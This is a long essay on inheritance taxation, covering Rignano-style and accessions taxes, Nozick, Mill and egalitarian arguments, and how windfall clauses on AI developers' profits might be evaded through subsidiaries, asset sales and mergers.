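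Fleischer's solution is the middle one in the table. She would assume that an inheritance grows at the rate American government bonds pay over the same period, taken here to be 4%, and count that much as inherited. She would credit the heir with anything above that amount. Fleischer reasons that anyone can earn the bond rate just by waiting, whereas an heir who earns more has chosen an investment and taken a risk.

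The daughter's choice to keep her shares in the founder's company may contribute little to their growth. If she never looks at them, she has in a sense chosen to keep them, but the founder and the staff made them valuable. Starting with 100 also makes it easier for her to take risks. In such a case, the rule is far too generous as a measure of what she earned. But counting all the growth as inherited would be too harsh on a daughter who took over a failing company and rescued it. No formula can distinguish these two heirs, but Fleischer's at least requires only a recorded value and a published interest rate.

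Awkwardly, this tax would take the smallest share from the families whose capital grows fastest, and an AI boom could produce many such families. Ignoring the personal exemption, a 40% tax on the inherited 324 comes to about 130 in both rows of the table, which is 35% of the fortune that grew slowly but only 7% of the one that grew fast.

Fleischer's formula does solve one problem with the simpler rule, which is that subtracting the original sum rewards delay. At 4% interest, a tax of 40 paid in thirty years costs only about 12 in today's money. If the inherited amount grows at the same rate, the bill after thirty years is 130, which is still worth 40 today.

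### Telling old money from new

Economists and lawyers noticed the difficulty of tracing wealth as soon as Rignano's plan reached Britain. *Property and Inheritance* gives the example of a couple of tramp steamers that might have been worth half a million pounds in 1919 and almost nothing in 1922. The economist Hugh Dalton suggested reducing the problem by using only two categories and taxing inherited property at much higher rates than property its owner had accumulated. That removes the need to distinguish a grandfather's money from a great-grandfather's, but not the need to separate inherited wealth from the rest.

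Fleischer would use tax returns to separate inherited wealth from new wealth. The founder's executor would declare how much of the estate the founder had created, and the rest would count as inherited. The founder's daughter would file a return recording what she received. When she later passed money on, the tax authority would take the recorded value, add interest at the bond rate, and treat that amount as inherited. American law already makes one estate's tax depend on an earlier return, since a widow can use any exemption her husband's estate left unused. But a couple's records usually don't have to be kept as long as records spanning two generations.

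The method ignores what happens to the steamers after an heir receives them. If she received them in 1919, she would have half a million pounds on record, plus interest, even if they were worthless three years later. She could have sold them at once, but it is a lot to expect a grieving daughter to foresee a shipping slump. Her own heirs would pay tax only on what they received from her.

Another difficulty is that Fleischer's rule would let a parent shift tax from one child to another by choosing the order of her gifts. Suppose the founder's daughter inherited $10 million, saved $5 million, and has a son and a daughter of her own. (This example ignores growth and exemptions, which don't affect the point.) Fleischer would count the first $10 million she gives away as old money, whoever gets it. If she gives her son $10 million and later leaves his sister $5 million, he pays $4 million and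 his sister pays nothing. If she gives his sister the $5 million first, each child pays $2 million, so the total tax is the same.

Fleischer considered dividing the old money equally among the children instead, which would give each a taxable amount of $5 million. A mother with no savings of her own could then leave the whole $10 million to her son, who would pay tax on only half of it.

Heirs might also give money away before they inherit. A woman who expects $10 million from her father could give her child $1 million of her own savings now and live on the inheritance later. Under Fleischer's catch-up tax, $1 million of what she receives when her father dies counts as a second transfer, because she has in effect already passed it on.

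### Heirs who spend the inheritance and save their wages

Under a rule that subtracts only what remains of an inheritance, an heir can escape the tax by spending the inherited money first. Fleischer imagines a woman who inherits $10 million, wants to spend $10 million on a trip around the world, and has an idea for a business that will make her $15 million. She ends up with $15 million whether she travels before or after starting the business. If she travels afterwards, perhaps $14 million of that counts as inherited once interest is added. If she travels first, she can say that she spent the inheritance and made everything she has left.

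So Fleischer would count the inheritance whether or not the heir still has it. The exemption of $500,000 or more would protect most families with modest inheritances from this rule, including the children of the teacher who lost her inheritance in a friend's business.

It would not protect the heirs of a woman who inherits $10 million, loses it all on shares in the video rental chain Blockbuster, and then turns a few thousand dollars into $10 million by investing early in Google. Fleischer would treat all of the $10 million from Google as inherited, arguing that without the inheritance the woman would have lost $10 million, made $10 million and ended with nothing. But without the inheritance, the woman would not have had $10 million to lose on Blockbuster. If the few thousand dollars came from her wages, she might have ended up with the same Google shares without inheriting anything.

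A better reason for the rule is that an exception for lost money would give heirs an incentive to lose it or to claim that they had. The tax authority can't easily tell a foolish investment from a generous one in a friend's company. This is a good administrative argument, but the rule still sometimes taxes wealth that the heir did earn.

### Trusts and gifts to grandchildren

Rich families often put their money in trusts that last for several generations. A founder might leave shares to trustees, who pay the income to her daughter for life and then hand the shares to her grandson. The daughter never owns the shares or leaves them to anyone, so a tax on her bequests would not apply to them.

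Fleischer would tax the grandson when the trustees hand over the shares. An earlier date might suit the aims of the tax better, since a young man who is sure to inherit a fortune can borrow, take risks and attract politicians' attention. But until the trust pays out, he may have no money to pay the tax, and it may be unclear how much he will get, because his mother could have another child or the trustees may be free to choose how to divide the shares. A trust that pays out little can therefore postpone most of the tax for a long time.

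The treatment of growth partly makes up for the delay. If the daughter had no control over the trust's investments, Fleischer would count their whole value as inherited, including all the growth. In the example at 10%, 1,745 would count as inherited rather than 324. Yet if the founder had left the same shares to her daughter outright, and the daughter had kept them, most of the growth would have counted as the daughter's own. Two families could hold the same shares for thirty years and owe very different amounts because one used a trustee, so a well-advised founder would presumably give her daughter control.

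Halliday points out, in his replies to Barry and colleagues, that a family can put its wealth in a foundation or private company and keep control of it, perhaps while giving its own children jobs that involve little work. He thinks governments can deal with this by changing the laws that create such bodies. They would have to change those laws, because these bodies never die and have no heirs, so an inheritance tax never reaches the property they own.

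The subtraction rule would also let a founder avoid a tax on her daughter's bequest by leaving the money directly to her grandson. Fleischer would count this as a second transfer and tax the grandson at 40%, unless the daughter had already died. Without this tax, families rich enough that their children don't need the money could skip every other generation and halve the number of taxable transfers.

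This solution makes sense if the tax is meant to stop families from staying rich, but much less if it is meant to let people give away what they have earned, since the founder earned every dollar she leaves to her grandson. Fleischer accepts that the rule goes against the public's sense of fairness and hopes that few people will notice it.

The same disagreement about purpose arises when a childless heir leaves her fortune to a friend's child. The heir didn't earn the money, so an argument from earning gives her no more claim to pass it to the friend's child than to a child of her own. Halliday would still exempt the friend's child, because she may be the first in her family to inherit anything and taxing her would not break up an established dynasty. Fleischer followed him in her 2020 design but would now tax the child like any other recipient of old money, partly because voters might resent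 a law that treated family members worse than strangers.

The tax also needs records of which wealth was inherited, and nobody will have kept them when it begins. Rignano suggested treating between a third and a half of existing wealth as inherited. Fleischer cites studies that put the share between 15% and 46%, and suggests using a figure between a sixth and a third. Fleischer's range may be about right for a country as a whole, but a self-made founder with $9 billion on the starting date would have between $1.5 billion and $3 billion treated as inherited, which is what the tax is supposed to avoid.

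### Why spare the first inheritance?

The inequality that troubled Nozick begins with the first inheritance. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are unjust when they result from luck rather than choice, see no important difference between the first inheritance and the second. In a debate with colleagues, the political theorist Nicholas Barry argued that justice would in principle require a 100% tax on both, though he would relax the tax to respect other values, such as attachment to a parent's books or records. The philosopher Colin Macleod suggested letting people inherit about $50,000 tax-free, which he thought enough to express a family's love, and taxing away everything above that. He set aside how this would affect people's willingness to work and save. Macleod granted that old money may do more harm than new, but an egalitarian who wants to prevent that harm should want to prevent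 it from new money too.

Halliday replies that luck alone doesn't make an inheritance unjust. Otherwise it would be unjust for him to inherit his grandfather's old beer tankard when someone else inherits nothing. He thinks inheritance becomes unjust when it helps to maintain a hierarchy of groups, and a first inheritance often helps to weaken one. An inherited deposit for a house, for example, may keep a family in the middle class when wages have stopped rising. He also cites evidence that inheritances make relative shares of wealth more equal, because wealth is spread less unequally among parents than among their children. A heavy tax on all inheritances could shrink the middle class and leave the very rich further ahead.

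Barry replies to the tankard example that a trivial inequality is a trivial injustice, so luck egalitarians can ignore it without giving up their principle. He also describes a woman with a rare illness that leaves her in constant pain but still able to work and see her friends. She belongs to no disadvantaged group, and nobody has cut her off from society, but most people would think she has a claim to help. If she does, bad luck can matter without any hierarchy. Neufeld criticises Halliday from the opposite position. He thinks hierarchy is unjust whether or not luck produced it, so Halliday could drop luck from his theory and still defend the tax.

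Macleod also replied that middle-class parents need to leave their children money for housing and education largely because public services are poor. In a society with excellent schools, affordable homes and free universities, people would need an inheritance much less to get ahead. Halliday says it isn't obvious which of these problems a government should treat as more basic, and most governments will have to set their inheritance taxes long before they have solved the others.

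Halliday gives good reasons for not taxing a deposit on a house, but they don't explain why the founder's daughter should receive $1 billion untaxed. He concedes that a very large first bequest remains a difficulty. He mentions the possibility of taxing every transfer at the same rate, say 50%, but lowering the exemption each time, from $2 million on the first transfer to $500,000 on the second and $25,000 on the third. The tax on a $600,000 house would then be zero when it passed to the owner's child, $50,000 when that child left it to a grandchild, and $287,500 the next time. The tax on the founder's $1 billion would be $499 million at the first transfer.

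This version fits Halliday's aims better than a zero rate does, because it taxes large fortunes immediately and still taxes old money more heavily than new. But it no longer lets people leave everything they have earned.

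## Whether a right to give is also a right to receive untaxed

A founder who objects to a tax on what she leaves will probably say that the money is hers to give. Suppose she is right, and she gives $1 million to her nephew. Nobody may stop her or make her choose someone else. The nephew then pays $300,000 in tax, as he might if she had hired him at a salary of $1 million. If she had given the money to a hospital instead, he couldn't have complained that the hospital had something of his.

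So an owner can be free to give even if the gift is taxed and the recipient had no claim to it. People often confuse the freedom to give with a right to receive the whole gift, and then any tax on the nephew looks like an attack on the founder's freedom. The two are connected to some extent, since a 100% tax on the nephew would make her freedom to give him money worthless. But a right to give needn't rule out every tax on gifts, any more than a right to hire people rules out income tax.

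A recipient's claim can conflict with the owner's freedom to give. *On Rights of Inheritance and Bequest* (Brassington, 2019) compares English and French law. In France, a parent with one child may freely leave only half of their property. The free part falls to a third with two children and a quarter with three or more. In England, people may leave their property to almost anyone, although a court can order reasonable provision for some relatives and dependants. A French founder's daughter therefore has a stronger claim than an English founder's daughter because her mother has less freedom to leave the property to others.

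### Limits on what a person may receive

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill held that the right to property includes a right to bequeath it but not a right to inherit it. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he argued that private property exists to guarantee people the fruits of their own labour and saving. He called receiving the fruits of other people's labour "a mere incidental consequence" of the institution, and thought that beyond a certain point it conflicts with the purpose that justifies private property.

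Mill therefore wanted to let owners dispose of everything they had, but to limit what any one person could receive by gift or inheritance. The limit would be high enough to provide "the means of comfortable independence", and anyone who wanted more would have to work for it. He accepted the inequalities that come from differences in effort, thrift and talent. If the limit were $1.65 million, a founder with $10 billion could still leave all of it to individuals, but she would have to divide it among more than 6,000 people.

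The philosopher D. W. Haslett proposed a similar lifetime quota, with a 100% tax on everything a person receives above it. Haslett's main reason was that "wealth is opportunity". He compared two races over a hundred metres. In one, Jones starts fifty metres ahead of Smith, and neither runs his fastest, because Jones expects to win anyway and Smith expects to lose. In the other, they start level and both try hard. The comparison is more convincing for a job that only one person can get than for the economy as a whole, where Smith can double his income even if Jones stays richer.

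Haslett also thought that inherited fortunes distort what an economy produces, because companies make what people with money want to buy. But this is a worry about concentrated wealth, and a quota on gifts does nothing about it while the founder is alive. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Inheritance* (2012) takes up Haslett's arguments but starts from the belief that adults should try to support themselves and that parents should raise children who are likely to be able to.

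A limit on receipts has very different effects from Nozick's subtraction rule, as the table shows. The table assumes that no recipient has received anything before.

| Bequest | What recipients get under the subtraction rule | What they get under a lifetime limit of $1.65 million |
|---|---|---|
| A founder leaves the $1 billion she earned to her daughter | $1 billion | $1.65 million |
| A man who inherited $1 billion, and still has exactly that, leaves it to his son | Nothing | $1.65 million |
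| A woman who inherited a house worth $1 million, and owns nothing else, leaves it to her son | Nothing | The whole house |
| A founder leaves the $1 billion she earned to 1,000 employees in equal shares | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Nozick and Mill both appeal to earning, but Nozick cares whether the giver earned the money and Mill cares whether the recipient did. The founder's daughter did no more to earn her billion than the rich man's son did to earn his, so Mill has no reason to spare a creator's first gift. He also has no reason to take the house. Someone who thinks earning matters therefore has to decide whose earning counts, and the answer makes a difference of nearly $1 billion to the founder's daughter.

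### An accessions tax with a ceiling

In 2025 the political theorist Fabri worked out a modern version of Mill's limit, complaining that philosophers who favour accessions taxes rarely give figures. In Fabri's American example, a person pays no tax on the first $45,900 they receive in a lifetime. The rate then rises steadily from 0% to 100% at $1.65 million, the most anyone may receive. Fabri interprets "comfortable independence" as an income of about the average American wage, $66,000 a year, which $1.65 million produces at 4% interest.

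If the rate applies to each further dollar, a person who has received *R* dollars in total, with *R* between the thresholds, owes

tax = (*R* − 45,900)² ÷ (2 × 1,604,100).

Someone who inherits $500,000 pays about $64,000, and someone who inherits $1 million pays about $284,000. At the ceiling the tax is about $802,000, so the heir keeps $848,000. That produces $34,000 a year, or half the average wage. For an heir to keep enough after tax for comfortable independence, the ceiling would have to be about $3.25 million.

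Fabri exempts spouses, charities and gifts of up to perhaps $1,000 a year, and allows extra for children whose parents die young. A parent could also give a child the right to buy a farm or company at its market price before the state auctions it, with a loan from the state if necessary. If a founder's daughter borrowed $1 billion at 4% to buy shares that grew at 10%, she would gain about $60 million in the first year without having done anything to earn it. The state would have to restrict such loans, or the exception would undo much of the limit.

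Fabri argues that this tax would do more than existing inheritance taxes to equalise opportunities, protect democracy and keep some connection between wealth and work. Existing taxes don't set a high standard. In the rich countries that have them, these raise about half a per cent of revenue on average, and only Ireland counts what a person has received over a lifetime. Fabri leaves open whether an accessions tax would also be better than Rignano's.

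The libertarian Murray Rothbard held that people who own their labour and property must also have the right to give that property to anyone they wish. Fabri replies that ownership always has limits, since nobody may leave money to a terrorist organisation. This example shows that a right to give can have exceptions, but not that leaving money to a rich daughter should be one of them. Terrorists would use the money to hurt people, while she might spend it on something harmless, such as a boat. Fabri therefore has to rely on the harm that large inheritances do together, even when no single heir does any.

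### Taxing an inheritance like a salary

Fleischer (2023), in *Death and Taxes*, argues from libertarian premises for a tax on recipients. She imagines two friends, Anna and Mary. Anna inherits nothing and works as a housekeeper, while Mary inherits millions from her father. In the United States, Anna pays income tax on her wages, but Mary owes no income tax on her inheritance, however large. Her father's estate may owe estate tax, but only on the amount above a very large exemption.

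Most libertarians accept some taxes as payment for what the state provides, such as police and courts, and many think people should pay in proportion to the benefit they receive. Fleischer argues that income is the best workable measure of this benefit, because it covers both what people spend and what they save. Someone who is given $1,000 can do as much with it as someone who earned it or won it in a lottery. So Mary should pay tax as Anna does, with an exemption for birthday presents and small bequests.

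A libertarian could reply that protecting the fortune costs the state no more after Mary receives it. If her father had lived another thirty years, the police would have guarded the same property, and the state would not have charged him again for receiving it. Fleischer can answer that Mary now controls millions that she didn't have before. That answer is good if taxes should depend on how much a person gains, but weaker if they are supposed to be the price of a service, since prices are usually related to costs.

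The giver often hasn't paid tax on the money, contrary to another common objection. Americans pay no income tax on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell them, and if they die first, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain up to that point. Fleischer cites estimates that such gains make up 32% of estates worth a few million dollars and 55% of those worth around $100 million. An AI founder may be an extreme case, because her shares may have cost her almost nothing. Fleischer would tax the gain at death, as Canada does, and then tax the recipient too. If both taxes had a flat rate of 20% and no exemptions, a founder's estate would pay $20 million on shares worth $100 million that had cost her nothing, and her daughter would pay $16 million on the $80 million she received.

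The founder might call that double taxation. Fleischer compares it with a lawyer who pays tax on his earnings and then pays a mechanic, who also owes tax. But the lawyer gets a repaired car, and the founder gets nothing back from her daughter. Fleischer replies that the founder had the use of the money, including the pleasure of deciding who should have it next. Fleischer's case is stronger because mother and daughter are separate adults who each control the fortune in turn, and she admits that the objection has some force for gifts to young children. She also points out that people pay sales tax on cars they bought with taxed wages, so a libertarian should care about the total tax burden.

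Some libertarians think that gifts deserve special protection because they express who the giver is, but people also express themselves through their work, and they pay tax on their wages. Many bequests don't express much anyway. Fleischer cites a review by the legal scholar Lily Batchelder, who concluded that about half of the wealth people pass on is accidental, left over from what they had kept for their own old age, and that only about a fifth comes from a wish to benefit the heirs. These figures may not apply to the largest fortunes, though, since $10 billion is far more than anyone needs for old age.

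For very large inheritances, Fleischer adds reasons that should appeal to classical liberals, who allow the state a somewhat larger role. They believe that people should earn political power, and an heir with enough money can buy much of it through donations or by owning newspapers. Rich heirs can also escape competition for jobs. The economist James Buchanan compared this to an Easter egg hunt in which older children compete with younger ones. He thought people would agree to a head start that makes up for differences in inherited money but not in talent, because everyone gains when talented people use their abilities. Here too the size of each inheritance matters more than the size of the estate. A son who receives $20 million may never have to compete, while ten heirs who receive $2 million each probably will.

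### Property rights after death

The philosopher Loren Lomasky calls inheritance tax "an especially cruel injury", because it takes from the dead one of their last chances to secure what they valued. Collecting the tax from the recipient doesn't fully answer this objection. If a founder wanted her daughter to have $10 million and the daughter has to pay $3 million in tax, the founder's wish is still not met. Whether that wrongs the founder depends partly on whether the dead can have rights.

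Bird-Pollan argues from Nozick's own premises that owners lose their moral claims at death. Only an owner may transfer a thing, and by the time a will takes effect, the person who wrote it no longer owns anything. Enforcing the will as a matter of right would be like letting her give away her neighbour's house. On this view the state has no moral claim to the property either, so society could choose any rule from enforcing every will to taking everything.

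A follower of Nozick has several replies. The founder could sign an agreement today that her shares will pass to her daughter when she dies, and libertarians generally think that agreements are binding. If the shares really had no owner, then on Locke's theory they should go to the first person to work on them, and there is no obvious reason why that should be the state. *Death, Taxes, and Misinterpretations of Robert Nozick* objects that Bird-Pollan never shows that the state has the authority to collect the tax, and holds that Nozickians can reject the tax on this ground even if neither the dead nor their heirs have a right to the property.

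Bird-Pollan's argument also does not cover gifts between living people. Before 1932, when the United States taxed estates but not gifts, rich people gave away more while they were alive. A founder with legal advice and enough medical warning of death could do the same.

Without relying on Nozick's premises, Brassington distinguishes rights that protect a person's choices from rights that protect a person's interests, and he thinks choice can't explain bequests. An owner can choose to give up a thing, but a person who makes a will gives up nothing while she lives, and after her death she can't choose anything. A will isn't a promise either, because she may change it without wronging anyone. Nor can choice give anyone a right to inherit, since being free to refuse a slice of cake doesn't entitle a person to be offered one.

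A right to bequeath is easier to defend by appeal to interests, which Feinberg argued can survive a person's death. If someone spreads lies about a woman behind her back, it is bad for her even if she never finds out, and it is hard to see why her death should change that. The same could be true if someone cheats her children out of what she left them. Even if the dead have no interests, living people want others to take their wishes seriously, and a society that ignored every will would be treating those wishes as worthless.

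But other people have interests too. Brassington imagines an Aunt Mabel who wants to leave her property to a nephew. He would benefit from it, but so would strangers, and many of them need it more. If the state prevents destitution, as a rich state can, the nephew doesn't need the inheritance to live decently. Brassington concludes that a highly confiscatory tax might violate no one's rights.

This seems too quick. Strangers would also benefit from Aunt Mabel's savings while she is alive, and few people think that their needs entitle them to nearly all of it. Brassington needs a reason why an owner's interests count for so much less after death. He could say that she no longer needs the money herself, which is true and important. But if she had been saving it for her nephew, she didn't need it herself when she was alive either.

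Brassington is more convincing about love. If bequests strengthened family bonds, as Nozick thought, people with nothing to leave would presumably have weaker ones. The things that matter most in a family are often worth little, such as photograph albums or china ornaments, and no plausible tax would apply to them. Pedersen and Bøyum (2020), in *Inheritance and the Family*, examine five arguments of this kind, including the claims that generosity to one's children is a virtue and that a family owns its property in common. They find no strong objection to even a high inheritance tax, as long as it makes some special provisions.

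### Egalitarian reasons to allow some inheritance

Egalitarians, who want to reduce unfair inequality, need not oppose all inheritance. Gheaus (2026), in *Parental Partiality in Unjust Circumstances*, thinks that a just society would abolish most of it, but that parents in unjust societies are permitted to leave their children some money, and may even have a duty to. Suppose a girl called Letitia has a genetic condition that may cause a serious illness in her twenties. Treatment is very expensive, and no public insurance covers it. Few people would say that her mother does wrong by saving enough to pay for it.

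Gheaus thinks many parents are in a similar position, since even a careful and hard-working child can lose a job or fall ill in a country with poor public services. Parents brought their children into this situation and owe them loving concern. Both are reasons to insure the children against destitution. The money might go into an account that the child can use only in an emergency, and whatever is left would go towards making society more just.

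Gheaus's argument justifies only a modest fund, because a founder could protect her daughter against almost any misfortune with a tiny part of $10 billion. The argument also concerns what parents may do under bad laws, and doesn't imply that the state should leave bequests untaxed. If anything, it gives parents a reason to support public safety nets, which would protect their own children for less money and protect other people's children too.

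Bou-Habib and Olsaretti (2023), in *Uniform Inheritance*, go further and argue that every member of a new generation has a claim to an equal inheritance. In an ideal society, where parents differ only in how much they want to benefit their children, some parents would have a duty to save for this purpose even if they would rather spend the money. In actual societies, taxpayers would fund the inheritance. On their view, the founder's daughter does have a claim to inherit, but it is the same claim her neighbour has, not a claim to her mother's shares.

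Rawls's difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He thought larger inheritances could be allowed if they met this condition and left people with basic liberties and fair opportunities. Suppose that when bequests are banned, each member of the richer half of a society has 50 and each member of the poorer half has 30. When bequests are allowed, some people work harder for their children's sake, and taxes on their extra income help everyone else. Each member of the richer half now has 70 and each member of the poorer half has 40. The gap has grown from 20 to 30, but the poorer half would be worse off if bequests were banned, so they have no good reason to object.

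The same principle limits inheritance, because receiving money can make people work less. Bø, Halvorsen and Thoresen studied the whole population of Norway and found that small inheritances had a negligible effect on work but large ones reduced it significantly. In an earlier American study, Holtz-Eakin and colleagues estimated that a single person who inherited more than $150,000 was about four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. These findings are a reason to tax large receipts more heavily than small ones. People also seem less willing to work for distant descendants than for their own children, which supports taxing later transfers more heavily, as Rignano proposed.

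This argument doesn't depend on what the founder deserves. If she would have built her company anyway, out of curiosity or ambition, the difference principle gives no reason to spare her bequest. The economists Slemrod and Kopczuk predicted that a 50% estate tax would eventually reduce the reported wealth of the richest half per cent of Americans by 10.5%. Some of that reduction might come from tax avoidance rather than from less work or saving. If their estates shrank by the same proportion, the tax would still raise about $45 for every $100 they would otherwise have left.

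A ceiling like Mill's is harder to justify in this way. Once the founder's daughter has received $1.65 million, none of the founder's further earnings can go to her, whereas an 80% tax would still let her receive a fifth of them. Mill could answer that the founder can name another heir, but a parent who works late for her daughter's sake might not do so for a stranger's.

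## How AI returns leave the developer, and who counts as their creator

A limit on gifts and bequests applies only to wealth that somebody gives away. Money can leave an AI developer by at least eight routes, and only four of them are gifts. In the table, "a limit on second transfers" means a rule like Nozick's subtraction rule or a Rignano tax with a zero rate on creators.

| Route | Exchange or gift? | Does a creator make the transfer? | Does a limit on second transfers apply? |
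|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays a dividend | Neither: owners receive a return on shares they already hold | Yes, if a company can be a creator | No |
| A shareholder sells shares | Exchange | Yes for a founder, no for an heir | No |
| The developer sells its model or other assets | Exchange | Yes, if a company can be a creator | No |
| The developer merges with another company | Exchange of old shares for new ones or cash | Some of the shareholders may be creators | No |
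| A founder gives shares to a relative | Gift | Yes | No, because this is the first transfer |
| A founder leaves shares by will | Gift | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| An heir leaves inherited shares by will | Gift | No | Yes |
| A founder gives shares to a foundation | Gift | Yes | No, though the foundation's own grants are harder to classify |

A dividend mostly changes the form of what a shareholder owns. If a share worth $100 pays $5, the shareholder then has $5 in cash and a share worth about $95.

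A sale far below market value is partly a gift, even though contract law accepts very lopsided bargains. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which John Bridge wrote as a law student, cites a 1959 case in which English judges accepted three discarded chocolate wrappers as part of a valid bargain.

### A founder with $10 billion

Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares in an AI developer. She sells $4 billion of them to a pension fund, gives $2 billion to a foundation, and leaves the remaining $4 billion to her daughter. Over the next thirty years the shares triple in value. If nobody sells, the fund and the daughter each have $12 billion and the foundation has $6 billion.

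The fund paid the founder $4 billion, which was a fair price on the day of the sale, and it could have lost all of it. Its later gain of $8 billion doesn't show that she sold too cheaply and in effect gave it that money. She still had her $4 billion, now in cash. If she leaves some of that cash to her daughter, she makes another first transfer.

When the daughter leaves her $12 billion to her son, she gives away wealth that someone gave her, so the limit applies. Under Nozick's simplest rule, she may leave $8 billion and the state takes $4 billion. If the law instead treats all growth as inherited, she may leave nothing. Selling the shares first wouldn't help her, because she would have $12 billion in cash and still have inherited $4 billion.

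The founder's original shares are now worth $30 billion, and the limit applies to at most $12 billion (40%) of that. This result should satisfy someone who supports the limit only because heirs have a weak claim to pass on what they didn't earn. But it is disappointing as a way of sharing AI profits, because the state collects nothing until the daughter gives the shares away or dies, perhaps half a century after the developer built the system. If the founder sells or donates everything, the state never collects anything.

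### Subsidiaries, dividends and asset sales

A windfall clause applies much earlier, in the year the developer makes the profit, so a developer that wants to avoid paying has to move the profit elsewhere before anyone counts it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways to do this.

A company could assign its profits to subsidiaries that never signed the clause. If it divided $2 trillion among twenty of them, each would earn $100 billion and stay below the 0.1% threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the clause bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, just as companies already include the earnings of majority-owned subsidiaries in their accounts. American companies have postponed tax by leaving profits abroad, but a clause can count profits wherever the group earns them. Moving profits to escape a debt may also be a fraud on creditors or a breach of the duty to perform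 a contract in good faith.

A sister company is harder to deal with because it has the same shareholders as the developer but doesn't belong to it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes a developer that transfers its model to a sister company and then pays such a high fee to use it that no profit remains. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending the clause to all of a signatory's affiliates. That would correct the amount the developer owes, but the sister company would still hold the money, so the distributor would probably need its signature too.

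The developer might instead pay out its windfall as dividends before making the donation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this would be illegal, because American companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their liabilities, and a binding windfall clause creates a liability. English companies may likewise pay dividends only out of profits. This protection disappears if the promise is not legally binding when payment falls due.

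Finally, the developer could sell its AI system to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with AI assets worth *X* trillion dollars, of which shareholders would keep a third and the clause would take two thirds. If *X* is 3, the shareholders' part is worth $1 trillion. Suppose an outsider offers $2.7 trillion for the assets. The price counts as profit, so the clause takes two thirds and the shareholders keep $900 billion, less than the $1 trillion they had before. They gain only if the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, in which case the distributor gains as well. O'Keefe and colleagues add that directors who sold for less would fail in their duty to shareholders.

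The two-thirds share is only illustrative, since even the top rate in their schedule is 50%. With the schedule's rates, the argument is stronger in one respect. The rates rise with annual profit, so selling for a lump sum moves a company into a higher bracket. Suppose a model earns 2% of gross world product every year and is worth ten years' earnings, or 20% of gross world product. A developer that keeps the model owes about a tenth of its profits. If it sells the model for its full value and the whole price counts as profit in one year, it owes about a third. To leave shareholders as well off as if the developer had kept the model, a buyer would have to pay about 29% of gross world product for an asset worth 20%.

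### Payments that bypass the company

This argument about asset sales assumes that the developer receives the sale price. When shareholders sell their shares, the developer receives nothing, so the clause doesn't apply to the sale.

An ordinary sale of shares does not harm the distributor, because the developer is still a signatory afterward. In the example with $3 trillion of assets, the distributor can still expect $2 trillion. The shares are worth only $1 trillion, because buyers know that the developer will have to give away the rest, so the sellers bear the cost of the promise by accepting a lower price. If buyers expected the developer to escape its promise, they would pay up to $3 trillion.

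But a founder can also become very rich even if the developer never earns windfall profits. Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, so she might sell her shares for $4 billion while hopes are high and keep the money when the developer later fails. A windfall clause would take none of that money, but O'Keefe and colleagues mention a kind of contract that would take a share. When American local governments help pay for a sports arena, the contract sometimes gives the public part of the proceeds if the owner later sells the team at a windfall price. An AI developer can't promise its shareholders' money, so each shareholder would have to agree separately, as founders do when they pledge part of the proceeds from their shares.

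In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge describes a sale that is much more dangerous to the distributor. A large shareholder thinks one division of the developer has an 80% chance of triggering the clause soon, but few other people know this. The shareholder persuades the developer to sell the division to a company that hasn't signed, in return for shares in the buyer. The developer then hands those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend.

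Suppose outsiders value the division at $50 billion. Even if the whole price counts as profit, it is below the $118 billion threshold, so a developer with no other profits owes nothing. The division's system then earns 2% of gross world product a year for a company that never made a windfall commitment.

O'Keefe and colleagues answered that shareholders lose when their company sells an asset for less than it is worth. Here they recover at least part of that loss, because they now own part of the buyer. If the buyer was also worth $50 billion before the deal, they own half of it and receive half the windfall. That is more than the third they would have kept in O'Keefe and colleagues' example. Under the illustrative schedule, however, they would have kept about 90% of a profit that size, so the deal would leave them worse off. They would gain only if the buyer had been worth less than about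 $6 billion, so that they ended up owning nearly all of it. A small buyer with almost the same owners as the seller looks like the seller under another name, which makes the deal easier to challenge in court. A clause with low rates is therefore less exposed to this trick than one with high rates.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* describes another arrangement that works even with a large buyer. The buyer pays the developer in yearly instalments just below the level that triggers the clause, and pays the rest directly to the shareholders. For a model that earns $2.37 trillion a year, the developer would receive no more than $118 billion a year, and the buyer and the shareholders could split the $247 billion that the distributor would otherwise receive.

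A judge might well call this bad faith, but English courts have been reluctant to enforce broad duties of good faith. Bridge cites a 2013 case in which the Court of Appeal limited such a duty to two specific parts of a contract. But he also cites a 2007 case in which the High Court relied on a good faith clause to stop an early sale of land that would have deprived the other party of its commission. A distributor would ask for something similar, although a commission is a single payment and windfall donations might continue for decades.

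Directors' duties don't help the distributor much either. They give directors a reason to refuse a sale that makes shareholders poorer, but not a sale that makes shareholders richer at the distributor's expense.

### Whether a buyer or a merged company inherits the promise

After a full merger, the promise binds the company that remains. Under the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger* (2025), all "debts, liabilities and duties" of the merging companies attach to that company, and creditors can enforce them as if it had taken them on itself.

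A merger may even make the promise more expensive. Suppose a developer that has signed and a company that hasn't each earn 0.8% of gross world product. Alone, the developer owes about $8 billion a year. If the two merge and the clause applies to their combined profit, 1.6% of gross world product, the new company owes about $153 billion. A careful buyer would avoid this by buying the developer's shares and keeping it as a separate subsidiary. The developer would still be bound, but its parent would not have signed, so the parent's own profits would count only if the clause had been written to include them. The clause could forbid the developer from accepting a parent that refuses to sign, but the developer's shareholders could still sell to one.

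The buyer can usually avoid taking on the promise by purchasing the company's assets rather than the company itself. The Delaware Superior Court applied this rule in *Magnolia's at Bethany, LLC v. Artesian Consulting Engineers, Inc* (2011), a dispute about a block of flats with a leaking roof. An engineering firm, Meridian, had designed the building. Two years after its completion, another firm, Artesian, bought some of Meridian's assets for $130,000. When the flats' owners sued the developer of the building, it tried to make Artesian share the cost of repairs, estimated at $2 million. The judge dismissed the claim against Artesian because a company that buys another's assets generally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities.

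The court recognised four exceptions:

1. The buyer agrees to take on the liabilities, openly or by implication.
2. The deal is a merger in all but name.
3. The buyer is merely a continuation of the seller.
4. The deal is a fraud.

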